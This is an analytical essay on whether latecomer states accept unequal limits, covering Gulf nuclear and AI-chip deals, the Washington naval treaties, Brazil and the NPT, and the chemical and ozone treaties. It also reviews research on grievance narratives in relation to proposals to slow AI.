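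Two clauses made the inequality easier to accept. One preserved the UAE's rights under the NPT, so Abu Dhabi could say it was choosing not to use a right rather than losing it. The other guaranteed terms "no less favorable" than those the United States gave any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. The UAE was also giving up something it did not have, and it gained four reactors, built by South Korean companies, that now supply about a quarter of its electricity.

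Saudi Arabia would not make the same promise, and talks dragged on under both Trump and Biden (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). In January 2025 the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, gave a purely commercial reason. The kingdom has uranium deposits, and "we will enrich it and we will sell it", he told a conference in Dhahran. The crown prince had given a military reason in 2018, when he said on American television that Saudi Arabia would get a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. Neither man mentioned colonialism or a missed revolution.

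The refusal worked. World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 the two governments announced an agreement that Prince Abdulaziz and the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, had signed along with a separate deal on inspections. The agreement opens a path to Saudi enrichment of up to 20 percent, the conventional border between low and highly enriched uranium, and does not require the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that the bilateral inspections that replace the protocol seem to cover only sites where the two countries work together. Two side letters remain classified.

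Under the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal, Saudi enrichment depends on a two-year joint study of whether it would make commercial sense, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. A day after the deal was announced, Trump said the Saudis must also first establish relations with Israel (Abdalla, *Trump ties US-Saudi nuclear deal to Abraham Accords*, 2026). The deal's text contains no such condition, and AGSI notes that Saudi officials have avoided arguing with him about it.

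In early December 2026, the agreement was before Congress. Two Democratic senators had introduced a resolution against it on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that they expected a vote within days but that the resolution was unlikely to pass. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later in December but thought the new Congress could still make it hard to carry out.

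The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reports in *טראמפ בצרות* (2026) that the UAE invoked the special clause in its own agreement and demanded the better conditions that Saudi Arabia had received. If the report is accurate, the UAE had been willing to accept less than the United States allowed itself but objected when Saudi Arabia got more. Indian diplomats made a similar comparison between India and China.

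### Chips and the break with Huawei

Both countries have needed American licences for the best AI chips since 2023, because US officials worried that China would get the chips or access to them. G42, the UAE's main AI company, had several Chinese partners. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, so its choice of suppliers was in effect a state decision.

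G42 chose to work with American companies rather than Chinese ones. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. Within a few months, G42's investment fund had sold its shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments had supported. Saudi Arabia made similar commitments later and more quietly. In 2024 the head of one of its state technology funds said the fund would give up Chinese partnerships if Washington objected to them, and Humain later promised not to buy from Huawei.

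| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | G42 | Humain |
| Plans of May 2025 | A data centre campus of 5 gigawatts; up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year under a draft agreement | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years |
| American approval of November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 | The same for Humain |
| Conditions | Security and reporting rules; investment in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE | Security and reporting rules |

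The approvals were far smaller than the plans. At about two kilowatts a chip, 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s draw roughly 70 megawatts, while the Abu Dhabi campus is planned to reach 5,000 megawatts. Under the draft agreement, G42 would have received only a fifth of the UAE's chips, and American companies operating there would have received the rest. So the Emirates accepted reporting duties and limits on how many chips they could own and whom they could buy from. Few countries have accepted so much foreign supervision of their AI industry, yet officials in Abu Dhabi celebrated the deal as a success.

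Al Olama's history fits this conduct well, since a country that fears missing another printing press will accept demanding conditions to get one. But the UAE has also refused American conditions. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, and an official cited "sovereign operational restrictions" among the reasons. Washington had also wanted guarantees about Huawei, whose equipment was in the Emirati telephone network. The minister and his story were the same in both cases, but the UAE's alternatives were different. It could buy good fighters from France, and did, but nobody else could sell it chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers.

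The Emirates have since become a supplier themselves. In February 2026 G42 agreed to set up an Emirati-funded supercomputer in India, using chips from the American company Cerebras. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, explains that Indian rules will govern the machine and the data must stay in India. Joshi considers full independence in AI unrealistic for most countries. Gulf governments seem to agree, and their national histories make this fairly easy for them to admit.

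### "Soft regulation" at home

If Al Olama's lesson influences policy anywhere, it should be in domestic rules. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) examined the national AI strategies of the six Gulf Cooperation Council members: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait. They coded the documents for themes, counted which words stood out in each, and read related laws and policies up to January 2025. They found "soft regulation", their term for governments relying more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules. They write that this helps companies move fast but makes it doubtful whether anyone can enforce the principles.

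All six Gulf states had backed non-binding texts on AI at the United Nations and UNESCO, its cultural and scientific agency, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. Their absence from the treaty is weak evidence of their attitudes to AI, because the Council is a European human rights body.

The finding fits Al Olama's argument, but there are simpler explanations. All six governments want to earn less of their income from oil and gas, and Albous and colleagues find that economic goals dominate the strategies. A small country competing for foreign investment has a reason to keep its rules light, whether or not its leaders accept Al Olama's account of history. Written rules also matter less where a ruling family controls the main AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon can slow G42 down without a law, and a study of published documents would not detect such a slowdown.

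### Little response to the slowdown calls

Gulf governments appear to have said very little in public about the calls in September 2026 to slow AI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, but it committed them to discussion and research, not to any limit on AI.

They probably kept quiet because any clear answer would have annoyed someone they depend on. Trump had dismissed the slowdown, and he controls the chip licences and the Saudi nuclear agreement. The company heads who asked for the slowdown are also Gulf business partners. MGX, a fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI is to be a main user of the Abu Dhabi campus. A pause in training would also reduce demand for new data centres, though existing models would keep many of them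 busy.

The consent of the UAE and Saudi Arabia may not matter much. Neither country trains models at the frontier, and both run their largest AI projects on chips that need American approval. If the United States decided to slow AI down, it could add a safety condition to the chips' export licences, and the record since 2023 suggests that both countries would accept it. Each would want to be sure that the other didn't get a better deal.

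## Which other limits have latecomers refused, and which have they accepted?

The Emirati and Saudi chip deals are too recent to show whether a country will keep accepting a lower rank. Japan accepted a lower rank in naval power for nearly fifteen years, then rejected it. In Washington on 6 February 1922, it agreed with the United States, Britain, France and Italy to limit battleships and battlecruisers, then the most powerful weapons in the world. For every five tons that the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep three.

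### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of them could start building a new capital ship for ten years. In return for Japan's lower limit, the United States promised not to build new bases or fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. An American fleet sent against Japan would therefore have to fight thousands of miles from a proper dockyard.

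The Japanese delegation had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Naval planners in Tokyo assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 percent and 1.67 times at 60 percent. By the planners' assumption, Japan could probably survive a war at 70 percent but would probably lose one at 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the delegation had permission to settle for 60, so the American negotiators held out for it.

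Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, accepted the ratio because he thought an arms race would be worse. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget, and the United States could outbuild Japan many times over. The ratio would limit American shipbuilding too. His chief naval adviser, Kato Kanji (no relation), argued that a sovereign country was entitled to equality in arms and that 70 percent was the least Japan could accept.

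In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan got 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines, or just under 70 percent overall. These terms were better than those of 1922, but the reaction was far more violent. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through, and he died of the wound in 1931. Naval officers murdered another prime minister in May 1932, and a new navy minister then forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling as the United States and Britain. Both refused, and that December Japan gave the two years' notice that ended the Washington treaty for everyone at the end of 1936.

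Many Japanese saw the two treaties as a Western refusal to treat Japan as an equal partner, according to Lumen Learning's *Fascism in Japan*, a course text. Steven Ward, a political scientist, developed a theory of such reactions in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017). In his account, a rising country can tolerate a low rank as long as it expects to climb. It turns against the whole international order when its people conclude that it will never be allowed to climb, a belief he calls "status immobility". The Japanese had reason to believe this, because Western governments had refused in 1919 to write racial equality into the League of Nations' founding document, and the United States stopped Japanese immigration in 1924. Oh (2025) summarises the claim that a fixed racial hierarchy strengthens domestic forces that want to overturn the existing order. Moderate politicians had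 promised that cooperation would earn Japan respect, and they had no answer to the hardliners if rank depended on race.

Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019), in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*, differ over how well the evidence supports this theory. Anne Clunan thinks Ward persuasively shows that his rising powers did not face dangers that would explain such risky policies. Kanti Bajpai counts fewer than twenty primary sources across all the countries in the book. He also notices that Ward casts doubt on military and economic motives early in each case but admits by the end that they probably mattered. Ward says he cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

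Planners who cared only about defence should have asked for 70 percent in 1934, so Japan's demand for full equality is some evidence for Ward. But admirals who wanted to be rid of the treaty also had a reason to ask for something Washington was sure to refuse. *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), Sadao Asada's history of the Japanese navy, emphasises the struggle between the two Katos' followers and how strongly the 70 percent figure influenced naval thinking. Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931, which made war with the United States more likely and a treaty that favoured the American fleet more dangerous.

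Grievance can't be the whole explanation, because Japan already had most of its grievances when it accepted the ratio in February 1922, less than three years after the snub over racial equality. By 1934 different people ran the navy, and the country was moving towards war. The old resentment was useful to the navy's new leaders because it turned a dispute over tonnage into a question of national honour and made compromise dangerous for any politician who attempted it. Countries that aren't latecomers can feel this way too. France resented being put level with Italy and refused to let the Washington conference limit its submarines.

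Kato Tomosaburo was right about what would happen without the treaty. Once it was no longer bound by the limits, Japan built the two largest battleships in history, but in July 1940 the US Congress authorised more than 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single law.

### Brazil and the "freezing" of world power

João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a former foreign minister of Brazil, accused the superpowers in December 1970 of trying to freeze world power on the basis of two arbitrary dates. The first was 24 October 1945, when the United Nations Charter took effect and gave five countries a permanent veto. The second was 1 January 1967, the cutoff date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *El Continente Americano dentro de la Problemática Mundial*, Araújo Castro says the treaty treats strong countries as adult and responsible because they are strong, and weak ones as neither. He thought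 it also assumed, against all historical evidence, that power makes governments prudent.

The less familiar part of the lecture is closer to today's argument about slowing AI. Rich countries were then urging poor ones to limit population growth and warning them against industrialising too fast. He replied that most of the planet had not yet had the chance to be polluted, and that many countries would be stabilising at an extremely low level if they stayed where they were. He did not reject limits in principle, but he wanted countries to respect one another as equals before making concessions.

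Brazil's complaint differs from the Chinese and Indian ones because it concerns the future more than a past injury. In *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts*, Duarte (2017), a Brazilian disarmament diplomat, describes a country that sees itself as a significant player whose influence has never matched its size. He reports that Brazil had two main objections to the draft NPT: it divided the world into two permanent categories, and it banned peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and extract oil from shale. Argentina shared most of these objections and also stayed out of the treaty.

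Discrimination wasn't the only obstacle, though, because Brazil also held back from a treaty that treated it exactly like its neighbours. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Brazil signed in 1967, bans nuclear weapons throughout Latin America and makes no exception for any country in the region. Brazil insisted that the treaty allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and did not let it take full effect on its own territory until 1994.

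Brazil's armed forces ran a secret programme to enrich uranium after American opposition and money problems had slowed a civilian deal with West Germany. Duarte says Brazil and Argentina never raced each other for the bomb, and cites research in declassified files that largely supports this. Still, in September 1990 President Fernando Collor went to an air force base in the Amazon and publicly closed a deep shaft that looked very much like a nuclear test site. Foreign suspicions were therefore not entirely an excuse for keeping technology from Brazil.

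### Inspectors from next door

Brazil's relations with Argentina changed before its opinion of the treaty did. The two countries settled a long dispute over dams and river water in 1979, and civilian presidents replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new presidents visited each other's nuclear plants. Each government told the other about its success in enriching uranium before announcing it to the public.

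In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check each other's nuclear material. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants, and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. An agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which took effect in 1994, added international inspections. The two countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) only after that, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. They had first accepted inspection on equal terms from the one neighbour that might have threatened them. By the time they accepted the unequal treaty, it added little to the obligations they already had.

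The treaty had not become fairer, but Duarte gives several other reasons for Brazil's decision to join. Brazil faced no threat that nuclear weapons could have countered, almost every other country had joined, and staying out made its peaceful intentions hard to believe. It was also having trouble buying materials its industry needed. In 1995 the members had made the treaty permanent, so Brazil could no longer wait for it to lapse. It also decided it could argue for disarmament better as a member.

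A country can evidently accept a limit and keep its grievance about it. Araújo Castro's phrase stayed in use after Brazil gave up the policy it had justified. He repeated the argument in a 1971 speech, published as *The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure* (Araujo Castro, 1972). According to Souza, Presidents Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Dilma Rousseff were still calling for world power to be unfrozen in the 2000s and 2010s, after Brazil had joined the NPT.

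A country can also accept one limit and refuse the next. Brazil still declines the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections and which the United Arab Emirates accepted. Its 2008 defence strategy rules out any new restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on their own disarmament. In a report to the treaty's members, Brazil (2015) described non-proliferation as only a means to a world without nuclear weapons. At the review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) said that additional protocols are voluntary and that existing inspections, including those by ABACC, already give credible assurance. In a separate statement that day, Brazil (2026) called peaceful nuclear energy a right that is "neither conditional nor derivative". UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reports that the conference ended without agreement, so the nuclear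 powers gave Brazil no reason to reconsider.

Brazil also has practical reasons. In 2004 it screened its centrifuges from inspectors to protect the design. It is also building a nuclear-powered submarine, and inspectors cannot easily track fuel that is at sea for months. Brazil says the submarine will carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. It also says it is working out special procedures with the IAEA.

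Brazil has so far lost little by refusing the protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporters' club that had once shut India out, agreed that a regional inspection system could stand in for the protocol for the time being. The nuclear powers want Brazil to accept the protocol, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which supports abolishing all nuclear weapons, also urges it to do so.

### A chemical ban for everyone

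The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, gives no member special privileges. Every member must give up chemical weapons, declare any stocks and destroy them under international inspection. A note on the *Chemical Weapons Convention* page of the government of Madhya Pradesh, an Indian state, praises the treaty for putting all members "on an equal footing". India and China signed within days and had ratified it by the time it took effect in April 1997.

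Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention required India to give up more than outsiders had expected. India had presented itself as having no chemical weapons, including in a 1992 joint declaration with Pakistan. In 1997 it unexpectedly declared 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, according to *India Finishes Destruction of its CW Arsenal*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute IDSA. By March 2009 it had destroyed all of it, the third country to finish, after South Korea and Albania.

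Giving up its chemical weapons was a real concession for India, though not a painful one. IDSA calls the arsenal rudimentary and says that less than 2 percent of the chemical was in artillery shells, with most of the rest in bulk containers. India also had its nuclear option to fall back on. The countries with the largest stocks gave up far more. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 27,000, together over nine tenths of the 72,304 tonnes that eight countries destroyed, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States finished only in July 2023, many years after its original deadline, but the five nuclear powers have never come close to eliminating their nuclear arsenals under the NPT.

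The convention also addressed one of China's historical grievances. Japanese troops left hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions in China in 1945, and some still injure people who dig them up. Under the convention, a country that abandoned such weapons on another's territory must pay to destroy them. The work has been slow, but Beijing gained a legal claim on Japan by accepting a limit on itself. Very few other treaties have given a former victim such a concrete reason to sign.

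The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members, but Egypt has never joined. It points to Israel, which has nuclear weapons and has not ratified the convention. Egypt did join the NPT, even though that treaty sets different rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states. Egypt objects to Israel's nuclear arsenal, which a chemical ban would leave in place.

### The supplier group that stayed

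The Chemical Weapons Convention's equal ban did not end the complaints about trade either. In 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western companies, fifteen governments formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls. It now has 42 member countries and the European Union. When governments were negotiating the convention, non-aligned countries argued that Article XI, on economic and technical development, would leave no place for such trade barriers between members. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), the group's members answered that their controls served the convention's purpose. They kept the controls and reaffirmed their commitment to them at a meeting in Paris in June 2026 (Australia Group, 2026).

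Countries outside the group thus have to obey the ban and are also affected by export lists they did not help draw up. The controls have a purpose, since the same chemical can be used to make ink or mustard gas. Brockmann acknowledges that some outsiders see the group as a secretive cartel, and recommends that it be more open and admit new members.

China has campaigned on this complaint at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted its resolutions on the peaceful use of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many governments read them as an attack on all export control groups. Brockmann attributes the resolutions' wide support to developing countries' old grievances about sanctions, export rules and particular licence refusals, and to the current contest between China and the United States. India was by then helping to write the control lists as a member of the Australia Group, but it abstained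 all three times because it was not ready to vote against countries that still complained about the lists.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund and grace period

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal that rich countries would freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. A developing country could wait ten years before following the same schedule if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year.

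China and India stayed out despite this grace period, which only delayed the cost of switching to substitutes. They expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator, and they used at most a few hundredths of a kilogram of the chemicals per person, while Americans used more than a kilogram. Their delegates argued that rich countries had caused the damage and that Western chemical companies would now profit from selling the substitutes.

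China and India were latecomers with leverage over rich countries, because their CFCs would damage the ozone layer just as much as anyone else's. If both countries had increased their use to the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, their 1.9 billion people would have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986. Most of the benefit of the rich countries' cuts would have disappeared.

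In London in June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones, and to set up a Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into the fund, which covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching from CFCs, such as refitting a refrigerator factory for a new coolant. The first budget was $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Seven rich and seven developing countries govern the fund, and a decision needs a majority in each group. Members also acknowledged in the new text that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on getting the money and technology.

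China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol's fund for developing countries answered their main objection, but its trade rules gave them another reason to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, products containing them, so a country that wanted to export refrigerators could not easily stay outside. It is hard to tell how much the fund would have achieved without these restrictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts similar pressure on non-members by restricting their trade in certain chemicals.

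The Montreal Protocol has worked well, and scientists have detected violations. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers.

Persuading countries to limit AI on these terms would be much harder. China and India could give up CFCs because refrigerators with new coolants keep food just as cold, but nobody has a safe substitute that does everything a more capable AI model would do. CFCs also gave no country a lasting advantage over its rivals, whereas governments want advanced AI partly because others may get it first. And while other countries can measure CFC emissions in the atmosphere, AI development leaves no such trace.

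Compensation would cost far more as well. The ozone fund's first $240 million would buy 8,000 advanced AI chips at $30,000 apiece, too few to matter to China. The grace period gave India ten more years of CFCs in its refrigerators, which did little harm to the United States. But if the leaders in AI stopped for ten years while a latecomer carried on, the latecomer would probably overtake them.

### Terms, threats and results

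Fair terms and money helped, but neither was decisive. Brazil joined the NPT without either, once it no longer had a rival to fear, and Japan left a treaty that had given it good concessions in return for accepting a lower rank. Latecomers usually did accept a limit eventually if they saw little danger in it, though often decades late.

| Case | Equal terms? | Compensation | Security threat | Result |
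|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaties | No: 60 percent of American capital ships | No new American or British bases nearby | High, and rising after 1931 | Accepted in 1922, ended in 1936 |
| Brazil and Argentina, NPT | No: two classes of member | None directly, but easier access to technology | Low by the 1990s | Refused for over 25 years, then joined |
| China and India, chemical weapons | Yes, but supplier controls remained | For China, a Japanese duty to clear old munitions | Real, but other weapons mattered more | Joined; India destroyed its stock |
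| China and India, ozone | No: easier for developing countries | A fund and ten extra years | None | Refused in 1987, joined by 1992 |

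## Do the narratives change decisions, or justify decisions made for other reasons?

Japan, Brazil, China and India all had historical grievances when they refused limits, but they also had other reasons to refuse. A diplomat's mention of an old injury therefore doesn't show why the government refused. We should expect governments to act differently in other situations depending on whether history drives such decisions or only justifies them.

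| Situation | If the history drives decisions | If the history only justifies them |
|---|---|---|
| A country's interests change but its history doesn't | Policy changes slowly or not at all | Policy changes, and officials drop the history or find a new lesson in it |
| Another country has similar interests but no such history | It accepts limits more readily | It refuses in much the same way |
| Nobody is watching | Officials still refuse | Officials weigh costs and benefits |
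| Somebody reminds people of the history | They become less willing to accept a limit | Their willingness stays the same |

In a survey experiment, researchers can themselves remind people of a historical grievance. For the other situations, they rely on the historical record, in which several things usually change at once.

### Miller's speeches and cases

Manjari Chatterjee Miller calls the outlook that colonial rule leaves behind "post-imperial ideology". She found a sense of victimhood in former colonies' United Nations speeches, and checked whether this could be due to chance by also dividing the world's countries at random in 200 ways. Vocabulary differed significantly more between former colonies and other countries than between the randomly divided groups.

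Comparing the result with a random division of countries is a sensible check, but it doesn't separate the effects of colonial history from those of poverty. Former colonies are poorer on average, while a random division mixes rich and poor countries in both groups. Some of the language of victimhood may simply be how poor countries ask for better terms.

Miller then looked for effects on three decisions. In 1960 China offered to give up its claim to the eastern part of its disputed border with India in exchange for keeping the western part. India refused, and the two countries fought a war in 1962. Miller argues that each country saw itself as the victim and the other as the victimiser. Pardesi thinks security explains more, because China needed the western territory for the only road into Tibet that stayed open all year, and could spare the eastern territory.

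Miller compared Indian media from 1974 and the late 1990s and found that talk of peaceful purposes had given way to talk of "nuclear apartheid". She asks why India waited until 1998 to test again if security was its main concern. Pardesi answers that American pressure stopped India from testing in 1983 and 1995. He accepts that resentment of the nuclear treaties may explain the timing of the 1998 tests, but he attributes the decision to go nuclear to security. A reviewer of Miller's *Wronged by Empire* in the Asan Forum, a journal on Asian affairs, wondered why other victim states that could have built a bomb did not.

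The strongest case for Miller's theory is China's opposition in 2005 to a permanent seat for Japan on the UN Security Council. A seat would have honoured a country that China believed had never faced up to its wartime record, and Pardesi finds this explanation plausible. But China had supported Germany's bid, even though Germany seized a Chinese port in 1897 and a German field marshal commanded the foreign armies in China after the Boxer Rebellion of 1900. If the Century of Humiliation counted against Japan but not Germany, China's rivalry with Japan at the time was probably part of the reason. The United States played a smaller part in that century than Japan or Britain did, so its present rivalry with China is likely to hurt an American proposal on AI more than historical grievance would.

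Pardesi's most serious objection is to Miller's theory itself. Miller makes the pursuit of territory and status part of post-imperial ideology, and also expects the ideology to show when territory or status is at stake. States with no colonial past also defend their borders and status, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

### Defeat, anger and the use of force

Barnhart (2020), in *The Consequences of Humiliation*, starts from particular events instead of a general outlook, which makes her claims easier to test. She defines humiliation as the emotional response to a loss of status that people think their country did not deserve. This may happen when a state loses to a weaker opponent, or when other states refuse it rights it thinks go with its rank. The Chinese complaint about chips is closer to the second case.

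Barnhart used a database of international disputes ranging from threats to full-scale wars. States that had suffered a military defeat were 42 percent more likely to start a dispute in the next ten years than states that had not, according to Deborah Larson's summary in *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews by political scientists. For example, a state with a one in ten chance of starting a dispute would have about a one in seven chance after a defeat. Great powers often targeted a third country, especially after twenty years, while smaller states tended to target the country that had beaten them.

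Barnhart's case studies draw on leaders' own words. France lost to Prussia in 1871, annexed Tunis ten years later and later claimed part of the Congo. The Soviet Union built up its nuclear forces after it backed down over Cuba in 1962. She also ran survey experiments in which Americans read about their country's military failures or about other states ignoring its rights. These readers supported more aggressive policies than people who hadn't read such accounts, though anger explained more of the difference than humiliation did.

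Other political scientists admired the book but doubted that humiliation explained all of this. Joseph Parent noted that the European empires, "only one of which lost the Franco-Prussian War", expanded in very similar ways in the late nineteenth century. Michael Masterson pointed out that Barnhart chose cases in which conflict did occur, and that a lost war changes a country's economy, army and government as well as its mood. Kathleen Powers was more persuaded, because states were especially likely to start a dispute after losing to a weaker opponent, and a simple wish to finish what they had failed to do doesn't explain that very well.

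Parent also objected to Barnhart's advice to treat leaders' talk of humiliation as sincere. He wrote that calling something humiliating "justifies extreme responses", so politicians have a reason to do it even when they don't feel humiliated.

Starting a dispute is different from refusing a limit, and Barnhart's statistics follow countries for only a decade or two after a defeat, whereas the First Opium War began nearly two centuries ago. Her discussion of peace treaties is the part of her argument closest to AI restraint. She considers treaties especially demoralising when they impose lasting restrictions and a lower rank on the loser. Among recent American AI proposals, the House committee's plan to limit China's computing power to a tenth of America's looks most like such a treaty.

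### Politicians who come to believe the story

Many leaders have invoked humiliation when arguing for war. Masterson (2020), in *National Humiliation and International Conflict*, considers it impossible to know from such cases whether humiliation shaped what the leaders wanted or whether invoking it was "an attempt to justify a conflict they already desired". Nobody can observe what the same leaders would have done had they not felt humiliated.

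Masterson therefore ran two experiments that manipulated humiliation directly. In one, choosing conflict cost the participants real money. Humiliated participants chose conflict more often in both experiments because they gave less attention to its costs. The results didn't support his other prediction, that they would also worry more about losing status in future.

He looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in a collection of more than 1.6 billion Chinese social media posts from 2009 to 2014. Posts about national humiliation were more likely than others to support military force, territorial claims or trade barriers. When humiliation posts increased, posts in favour of such policies increased over the following days. A single event, such as an incident at sea, could have caused both increases, so this evidence is weaker than the experiments.

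Masterson also found that political groups in twentieth-century China and India told stories of national humiliation mainly when they could blame an opponent for the event and avoid blame themselves, and when they wanted the public to make sacrifices. These conditions explained when the stories were told better than traumatic events did. His study ends in 1999, but later examples fit its findings. Narendra Modi blames India's missed start in chips on governments run mostly by his rivals. China's Communist Party teaches children about the failures of the Qing and says much less about the Cultural Revolution, which the party itself caused.

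This seems to support the view that politicians use history to justify what they already want. But Masterson adds that audiences notice when a speaker is faking, so parties that depend on a grievance story choose leaders who feel it, and even calculating leaders work themselves up as they speak. If he is right, a party can adopt a grievance because it is useful and end up with leaders who believe it. Whether the story drives or justifies policy would then depend partly on how long the party has been telling it.

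### A textbook passage and a Huawei question

In an online experiment published in 2023, Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao tested the Century of Humiliation narrative on 1,890 Chinese city-dwellers. Each person read one of four texts, chosen at random. The first came from school textbooks and presented the Boxer Rebellion as a heroic movement against cruel foreign powers. The second, by Chinese historians, included the Boxers' own violence. The third was about the Chinese women's volleyball team winning at the 2016 Olympics, and the fourth was about interior design.

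The textbook passage raised readers' sense of national victimhood by 0.13 standard deviations compared with the text on interior design, according to Jinwen Wu, who replicated the analysis. That would move a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Love of country did not change. The more balanced history did not significantly change readers' sense of victimhood.

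Readers of the textbook passage were also more likely to think foreign governments in disputes with China wanted to slow its rise, and less likely to think those governments were protecting legitimate interests. They supported tougher policies, particularly in the trade dispute with the United States and over American sanctions on Huawei. The Huawei question is the closest any of this research comes to chip controls. It suggests that the history makes people more eager to retaliate against a limit imposed by foreigners, but it doesn't show how they would feel about one their own government had negotiated.

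Among people without a college degree, the passage raised the sense of victimhood by 0.2 standard deviations, while graduates showed no significant change in that or in their views on foreign policy. Since nearly all senior officials have degrees, the graduate result is some evidence against the idea that the history drives their decisions, but it is weak evidence because each text had only about 190 graduate readers and the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. Stanford SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity* adds that respondents had heard this history for most of their lives, so the effect of one more passage may understate its full influence.

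Television propaganda also seems to affect attitudes. Mattingly and Yao, in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, showed real propaganda, including clips from television dramas, to more than 6,800 people in China. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility lasted up to a week. They did not change what viewers thought of the government's performance or make them more willing to protest against it.

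Chinese leaders also appear able to persuade a public that has learned this history to accept restraint. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) found that Chinese citizens approved more of their government's handling of territorial disputes when it emphasised past injustice by foreigners, but also when it justified holding back now by promising success later. Citizens disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they rather liked vague tough talk, even when no action followed.

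There is much less evidence of this kind from India. Charaniya (2025), in *War and Peace*, interviewed 2,513 Indians face to face and found that the peaceful settlement of one territorial dispute made people trust neighbouring states more, while violence made them more hawkish. He studied recent border disputes, not memories of British rule or technology denial.

No experiment appears to have tested whether any grievance narrative changes people's willingness to accept AI restraint. Researchers could run one without much difficulty. They could give half the respondents the textbook passage, then ask everyone whether they support the same limit on training AI models, telling some that Washington had drafted it and others that Beijing had. If the passage reduced support only for Washington's version, the grievance would be about who writes the rules, but if it reduced support for both, fear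 of falling behind would be the better explanation.

### Excitement about AI

In the AI Monitor, a survey by the polling company Ipsos, 84 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, against 38 percent of Americans. Articles on the AI race often credit these figures to Stanford, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its international opinion data from the Ipsos survey. Ipsos questions people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population, so the real gap may be smaller.

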